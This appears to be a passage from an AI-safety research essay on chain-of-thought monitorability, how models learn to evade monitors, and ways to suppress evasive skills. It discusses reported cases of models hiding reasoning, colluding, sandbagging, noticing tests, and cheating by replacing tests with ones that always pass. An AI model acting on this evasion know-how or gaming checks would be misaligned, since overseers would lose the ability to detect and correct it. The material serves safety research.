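OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect, and Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Access to the reasoning did not measurably change the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, all but one with more affected samples than any released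 model had.

The evidence against a large, general effect is stronger than the evidence against a small, specific one. In its review, Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the episodes where the grader can see its reasoning. If the grader marked it down each time, 15 in every million training episodes would be affected. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) A frontier training run may be large enough for even this to teach the model not to mention such goals, without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed anything of this kind at about 3 per cent.

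A model that had learned this might still reveal a harmful plan when it needed to work one out. Redwood Research therefore thinks this kind of training would damage evidence about a model's alignment more than it would damage control. In an earlier post on Anthropic, it similarly argues that training against the chain of thought mostly affects whether a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need, and does less to help it do difficult reasoning without writing it down.

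### Keeping reasoning away from graders

The obvious precaution is to hide the chain of thought from anything that sets the reward. Monitors can still read it to find problems, as long as their judgments don't affect training. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic would have needed a few hours of someone's time to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks of work to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training environments.

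Inspecting random samples would catch common errors but not rare ones. If an error affects 8 per cent of episodes, 100 samples will almost certainly include at least one affected episode. At 1.5 per cent, the chance is about 78 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is only 1 per cent. Developers can look for rarer errors automatically by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

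The rule has other drawbacks. Developers can't use reinforcement learning to correct bad reasoning directly, even when a monitor has found it, or to make reasoning tidier for customers who see it. Skaf and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has rewarded coherence in its models' reasoning. Graders might also be less accurate without the reasoning, but OpenAI found little difference in its grader's scores, so this effect may be small.

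The rule also doesn't remove every indirect pressure. If developers keep changing the training until a monitor finds less cheating, they may end up selecting models whose cheating it misses. Rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Redwood Research suspects that this effect explains more of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than the accidental grading does. In its view, Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so they reveal less of their thinking. A model may also inherit uninformative reasoning if developers train it on text from an earlier model.

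GPT-6 Astra is the clearest warning that the rule against directly grading the chain of thought may not be enough. It gained control over its chain of thought, although OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading. If OpenAI is right, a model can gain a skill useful for evasion without being trained against a monitor. GPT-6 Astra probably didn't inherit this control from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, because those models had almost none. Rewards for the final answer are a more plausible cause, but the experiments on such rewards measured how much the reasoning revealed, not how well the model could control it.

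OpenAI is now looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding concealment, and for alternatives such as monitoring a model's activations. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit in the system card.

### Is learned evasion narrow or general?

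There is some evidence that evasion may extend beyond the monitor used in training, which could make a different monitor kept in reserve less useful. In another experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model answered questions about what characters in a story believed, and lost reward for naming certain characters in its reasoning. It also began to avoid names it had never seen in training. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that obfuscation a model learns when only its outputs are graded can carry over to unseen tasks.

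Avoiding an unfamiliar name is still very similar to avoiding a familiar one. Skaf and colleagues worry that penalising something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to hide its reasoning about something dangerous, but they didn't test this. The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggests a limit, because reasoning gave the trained model no advantage when it had to hide its plan in both its reasoning and its output.

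How far evasion carries over to other monitors probably depends on whether the information is disguised or missing. A more capable monitor may be able to decode disguised information. Anwar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the best monitor for a model trained to disguise its reasoning was the model itself, which could decode its own disguised reasoning. Using a copy of the model as the monitor would solve the decoding problem, but the two might collude.

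If the information is missing, no reader can recover it. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most

√(2I)

where I is the information that the reasoning adds, beyond the prompt, about whether the model is misbehaving. If I is 0.02 in natural units, the improvement can't exceed 20 percentage points. If I is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't help at all.

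Yan and Hewitt found that a stronger monitor caught more cheating in the word-limit and programming tasks, where the reasoning contained clues such as a long list of topics or a draft of the code. It caught no more when models favoured Gemini's answers, because their reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer. Training that teaches a model to leave such clues out of its reasoning may therefore weaken every monitor that relies on the chain of thought, including ones the model has never encountered.

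## Can the skills be suppressed while general competence rises?

If some training strengthens evasion by accident, developers might also be able to weaken it deliberately. Targeted suppression means changing a model's data, training or activations to weaken one skill while keeping the rest. It is also the way to test whether skills that rise together can be separated. Researchers have had success suppressing factual knowledge, especially in biology. Evasive skills are harder to suppress because they rely heavily on general reasoning.

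### Why limit ability as well as inclination?

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They define capability control as hard limits on what a model can do, which hold in every context and even when someone tries to get round them. They describe alignment as softer because it depends on context. An answer may be fine in a classroom and illegal elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Such prompts fail if the model lacks the ability to do what they ask.

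Their examples mostly concern people misusing a model, but the argument also applies to AI control, where the adversary is the model itself. Suppressing an evasive skill would raise E, the level of general capability at which a model can evade its safeguards. If suppression raises E by s points but lowers useful ability by c points, U, the level at which the model becomes useful, rises by c, and the range between U and E grows by s − c. In the invented example where an evasive skill lagged 20 points behind an ordinary one, a method that raised E by 10 points and U by 2 would widen the lag to 28.

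Siddiqui and colleagues argue that hard limits are useful even if a fully aligned model would not need them, because alignment may fail. AI control starts from the same assumption. They also conjecture that most of the performance developers lose when they align a model comes from restricting its abilities, not from alignment itself. If so, c may be larger than advocates of suppression would like, though Siddiqui and colleagues concede that current training mixes restriction and alignment too thoroughly to tell.

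They also distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. A suppressed capability remains in the model and may return, while nobody can bring out one that has been removed. Here, "targeted suppression" covers attempts at both. Steering a model's activations can only suppress a capability, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove capabilities, but unlearning often fails to do so.

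### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous material is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Nearly 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set passed this search. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest, while a gentler version used a small classifier in the final phase of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

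The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that required them to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not measurably reduce their unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted relearning it through all 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred.

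That attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the effort required would not deter a determined person who had the right data. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking of models that anyone can download and retrain. A developer relying on AI control keeps the model's parameters private and is more worried that its own later training will restore the knowledge. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore it in the filtered models.

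The filter was imprecise, however. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the team's classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a more precise method, which removes individual tokens and reduces the unwanted ability by the same amount with less harm to other abilities. With 1.8-billion-parameter models, it made training 7,000 times less efficient on the unwanted subject, a deliberate lag of nearly 13 doublings of computing power. Developers could still align the filtered models afterwards, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings.

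Results were more modest at Anthropic, a frontier developer. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved its useful capabilities.

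Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it reads. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with access to the summaries. An agent that can search the web and open files can usually look up what filtering removed from its training data.

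### Filtering out text about oversight

*The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes applying the same idea to safeguards by removing training documents that could teach a model about its own internal workings or about methods for detecting and neutralising misaligned systems. The crudest version would remove the main forums for alignment research and the main online archive of machine learning papers. The post argues that developers could make large safety gains while losing almost no general capability, because they have barely started to trade capability for safety.

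The earlier experiment that filtered out text about subversion is encouraging, but a model that knows less about safeguards may still be able to get past them.

Not knowing which checks are in use would probably still slow a model down. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days trying to defeat a transcript check that OpenAI wasn't running. Suppose a model faces one of ten possible checks but doesn't know which. It tries them in random order, and each wrong guess has a 20 per cent chance of alerting someone. It would reach the right check unnoticed only about 45 per cent of the time, even if it could beat any of the ten. This protection depends on someone responding to the failed attempts, and it disappears if the model finds a file that describes the check.

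### Confining a skill to parameters that developers can delete

Data filters miss some unwanted material, and the model learns from what they miss. Gradient routing is meant to solve this by controlling where in the network learning happens. Each example in ordinary training can change parameters throughout the model, so developers set aside a small group of parameters for the unwanted material and delete them when training ends.

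In the version that Shilov and colleagues tested, text labelled as unwanted changes only the parameters set aside for it. Those parameters are switched off while the model learns from text labelled as safe, so that it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter, but once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those.

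The researchers measured how much got through by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / Spanish tokens that the labels missed

In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

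They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much retraining it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
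| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Gradient routing resisted retraining as well as the broader filter did and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Using it was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the computing power for training. The researchers used tiny models, though, and measured how well these models predicted biology text, not what they could do with the knowledge.

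A developer could also build a model with several removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a single model with a core for general knowledge and modules for particular subjects. Switching the modules on or off approximated five separate models, each trained on filtered data.

The work above concerns knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to cheating, which is much closer to an evasive skill. They added two sets of new parameters to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, the training update changed only the set to be deleted, and was twice as strong. Every other attempt changed both sets. The monitor's verdict never affected the reward, so the model earned no extra reward by hiding its cheating from the monitor.

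In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by filling in a program, and could cheat in three ways. The monitor detected only one, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model switched to removing a rule from the test, which it did on about 26 per cent of attempts. With gradient routing, it cheated in the detectable way on up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. Deleting the second set of parameters reduced all cheating to near zero. The model's solve rate on versions of the puzzles that allowed no cheating was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

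So the method removed kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't see, or at least kept them from developing. In this experiment, the model may have had no reason to look for a second way to cheat while the first one still worked. Ward and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation. In some simpler tasks, the model did use undetectable methods during training, and deletion still reduced them.

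The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of other models doing programming work. Half of the records showed cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did not cheat on any of 99 tasks. Before this training, the model cheated on about 30 per cent of them, as did a model trained only on honest records.

It isn't clear from this result that the model had lost the ability to cheat. It always tried to solve the task honestly, and Ward and colleagues present this only as evidence about inclination. Testing ability would require retraining the model to cheat and measuring how quickly it learned. They also note that the method can fail if useful skills settle in the parameters that developers delete, or if the model cheats on every attempt during training and so never practises honest work. The monitors in the reinforcement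 learning experiments were simple rules, and a language model monitor might behave differently.

### Unlearning, and how quickly it comes undone

Unlearning tries to erase part of what a finished model knows, which would save developers from training a new one. But unlearning is also much easier to undo. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all of a model's score on a test of hazardous biology returned after 200 retraining steps of eight passages each. Several earlier methods failed even when the model was retrained on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The paper's own method resisted retraining on those articles better, but not retraining on papers about related biology.

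If retraining a model on new text restores knowledge that the text doesn't contain, the model must have had that knowledge all along. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested this by retraining a small Llama model on part of what it had unlearned and then asking about the rest, much of which it had recovered. Harmless retraining restored the knowledge in most of the unlearned models. The paper concludes that current unlearning methods leave the target knowledge in place.

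Deceptive behaviour also returns quickly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one variant kept the deception rate at 2 to 3 per cent after retraining on ten of the examples that the model had unlearned, but the rate was 88 per cent after 25 examples. The model probably kept the ability to deceive throughout, and unlearning mainly reduced its tendency to do so, since 15 more examples are unlikely to have taught it the skill.

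This is less damaging for AI control than for a model that anyone can download, because a deployed model usually can't retrain itself. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that a developer who controls the parameters can reapply the same unlearning update after each round of training with little compute. But the developer would have to remember to do so and check that it had worked. If the last round of training had rewarded the skill, the old update might no longer remove all of it.

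### Steering models away from noticing tests

Test recognition is a special case, because developers may only need to suppress it while a test is running. They can do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations as it runs. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses an early attempt from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. During the later stages of training, the model had become more aware of being tested, and internal features related to evaluation had become active more often. Anthropic steered along those features, and along directions that separated real scenarios from fictional ones, which made the model mention tests less often.

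This lets testers estimate how far a good result depends on the model noticing the test. If the model behaves worse with recognition suppressed, it probably behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. The steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

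The second finding is reassuring only if steering removed the recognition itself, and not just the remarks about it. The first is also ambiguous, because steering a model's activations can disturb its judgment in other ways. The summary also reports that, across six steering conditions, more awareness tended to go with more misbehaviour, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well because they detect that they are being watched. Testers could also steer along an unrelated direction with the same strength, to see how much of the change comes from steering itself.

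*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers built a model that produces a marker when it takes a situation for a test, even if it doesn't mention tests. A line in the prompt saying the situation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Steering reduced it less. A line saying the model was in deployment also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. A frontier model might not believe such lines, so prompts may not work as well on one.

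Developers have also tried to prevent the habit of mentioning tests by leaving out training that seems to provoke it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on artificial temptations like those in its tests, but the model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspected that other training had encouraged it to think harder about the motives behind a prompt. Removing examples that mentioned tests had worked no better for o3 and o4-mini. The change to Opus 4.5's training may still have helped, since steering against test recognition reportedly no longer changed how often the model misbehaved. But if the habit comes from thinking about what people want, developers can't remove every source of it without giving up something useful.

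### From facts to skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works so well on biology because precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents never learns the facts. Toxic language and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter them out gave mixed results, and some of the filtered models were easier to misuse.

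Evasive skills don't fit neatly into either group. Evasion requires some facts about monitors and tests, but also the ability to plan and to guess what another mind will notice. A model can learn that ability from detective stories, accounts of fraud, negotiation advice and a great deal of ordinary conversation, rather than from a small set of documents. A filter broad enough to remove all this would leave a model with a noticeably worse understanding of people, including from its customers' point of view.

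Models can also reconstruct knowledge that developers remove. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may work out dangerous knowledge by combining the harmless facts that remain. This problem should get worse as reasoning improves. A strong model that has never read about monitors might still infer that one exists from a log file or from how its earlier work was rejected, while a weak model may not suspect it.

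But the methods themselves seem to work better on larger models. Token filtering became more effective with scale, and in gradient routing the leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Document filters may be an exception. Shilov and colleagues mention that the number of harmful examples needed to influence a model seems to stay about the same as models grow, so a filter for a large model has to catch a larger share of them. All of these models are far smaller than a frontier model, and none could have rebuilt much of what was removed by reasoning. The experiments are therefore little evidence of whether the methods would improve enough with scale to offset larger models' ability to do so.

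Training may affect how separable two skills are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2026 study in which a model was trained on one task well before another. The model learned the two tasks in separate circuits, which made later training to refuse one of them more precise. If this holds for complicated skills, developers could plan to keep skills separate from the start instead of trying to separate them afterwards. It would also support the "contingent" view of general capability, that abilities rise together because developers train them together.

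### Which of the four skills could developers suppress?

Disguising reasoning as text about something else looks like the easiest skill to keep weak. Hardly anyone needs a model to do it, so developers lose nothing by discouraging it, and current models are already bad at it. Reasoning without written steps, another form of hidden reasoning, looks like one of the hardest to keep weak. It makes a model faster and cheaper, and no filter could remove it, because it doesn't come from particular documents. Developers might limit it through their choice of architecture, unless OpenAI is right that Astra's improvement had another cause. A model's control over its chain of thought probably falls between the two. Earlier models did excellent work with almost no such control, and a separate stage of training can make reasoning more informative without a monitor.

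Developers could remove part of a model's ability to recognise tests by filtering out training data that names benchmarks and testing organisations. But models also recognise tests by noticing contradictory tool responses, a skill customers would want in an agent looking for a bug. Filtering would therefore probably delay recognition of crude tests but have little effect on recognition of realistic ones. Steering is more promising because it only has to suppress recognition during the test.

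Collusion is difficult to separate from cooperation, since it uses the same abilities for a purpose that overseers would reject. A company that wants its agents to divide up a project can't train that ability away. Developers have more control over how much practice agents get at colluding. They can avoid training agents together in settings where an unauthorised message board would help them, which is apparently how OpenAI's research model was trained. They can also choose a monitor from a different model family. That would leave the agents able to cooperate but make a secret understanding less likely.

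Subtle sabotage looks hard to separate from general competence. Finding security flaws requires knowing what they look like, and reviewing work well requires knowing what reviewers miss. Gradient routing might still weaken the habit of concealing flaws, as it weakened cheating, but it would need a monitor that recognised at least some of the concealment. Researchers would also have to show that they had removed the ability, not just the habit. Sandbagging is even harder to separate, because any model that can give the right answer can deliberately give a wrong one. Developers can make a model less inclined to underperform, or make its reasoning reveal that it is doing so, but they can't remove its ability to underperform without also removing its ability to answer correctly.

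### Hidden skills and missing knowledge

Many methods hide a skill without removing it, so suppression could make developers overconfident. They would measure a low score, conclude that the model was safe and give it more freedom, and the skill might return after the next update. Suppressing test recognition is especially risky because if training teaches a model to stop mentioning tests, developers lose one of the few signs that it has noticed them.

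Retraining offers a partial check, as it does for sandbagging. Researchers can compare how quickly a suppressed model and a model that never had the skill learn it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unlearned model recovered its biology seven times as fast as the model with the broader filter, revealing the difference between them. This check is harder for evasion because researchers would have to train a comparable model that never acquired the skill, and such a model may not exist if the skill is built from general reasoning.

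Siddiqui and colleagues also reply to the claim that knowledge in large models is too diffuse to remove. They say that making a capability harder to elicit is worthwhile even if removal is imperfect, because most attackers have limited resources. That reply is weaker when the attacker is the model itself, which may have thousands of copies and a great many attempts. If the model can recover a skill by reading a document, recovery takes almost no effort. It is much harder if it requires retraining and the model has no access to its own training. Developers should therefore test whether a suppressed skill returns when the model is given useful documents, as well as after retraining.

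Another objection is that filtering would deprive models of the knowledge they need for safety research. It would also weaken monitors, since a model that has never read about scheming may be slow to recognise it in another model. The proposal to remove alignment research from training data acknowledges a trade-off but assumes that the loss would be small. The loss may be small for a model that writes web applications, but it can hardly be small for one that has to find flaws in a monitor.

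Developers could supply the missing knowledge only when the model needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology when it works for trusted users. A safety researcher could likewise give a filtered model the papers that a project requires. The model would then know only about the safeguards described in those papers, and only while it had access to them. But a few papers may be a poor substitute for thorough training on the subject, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after the main training is less effective than knowledge present from the start.

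Gradient routing can produce two versions of a model from a single training run, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without it. Developers could give most of the work to the version without it and use the other for safety research and monitoring, with less access and closer human review. The version with the knowledge would be the model best equipped to evade its safeguards, so U and E would still lie close together for safety research, but this problem would affect far fewer copies.
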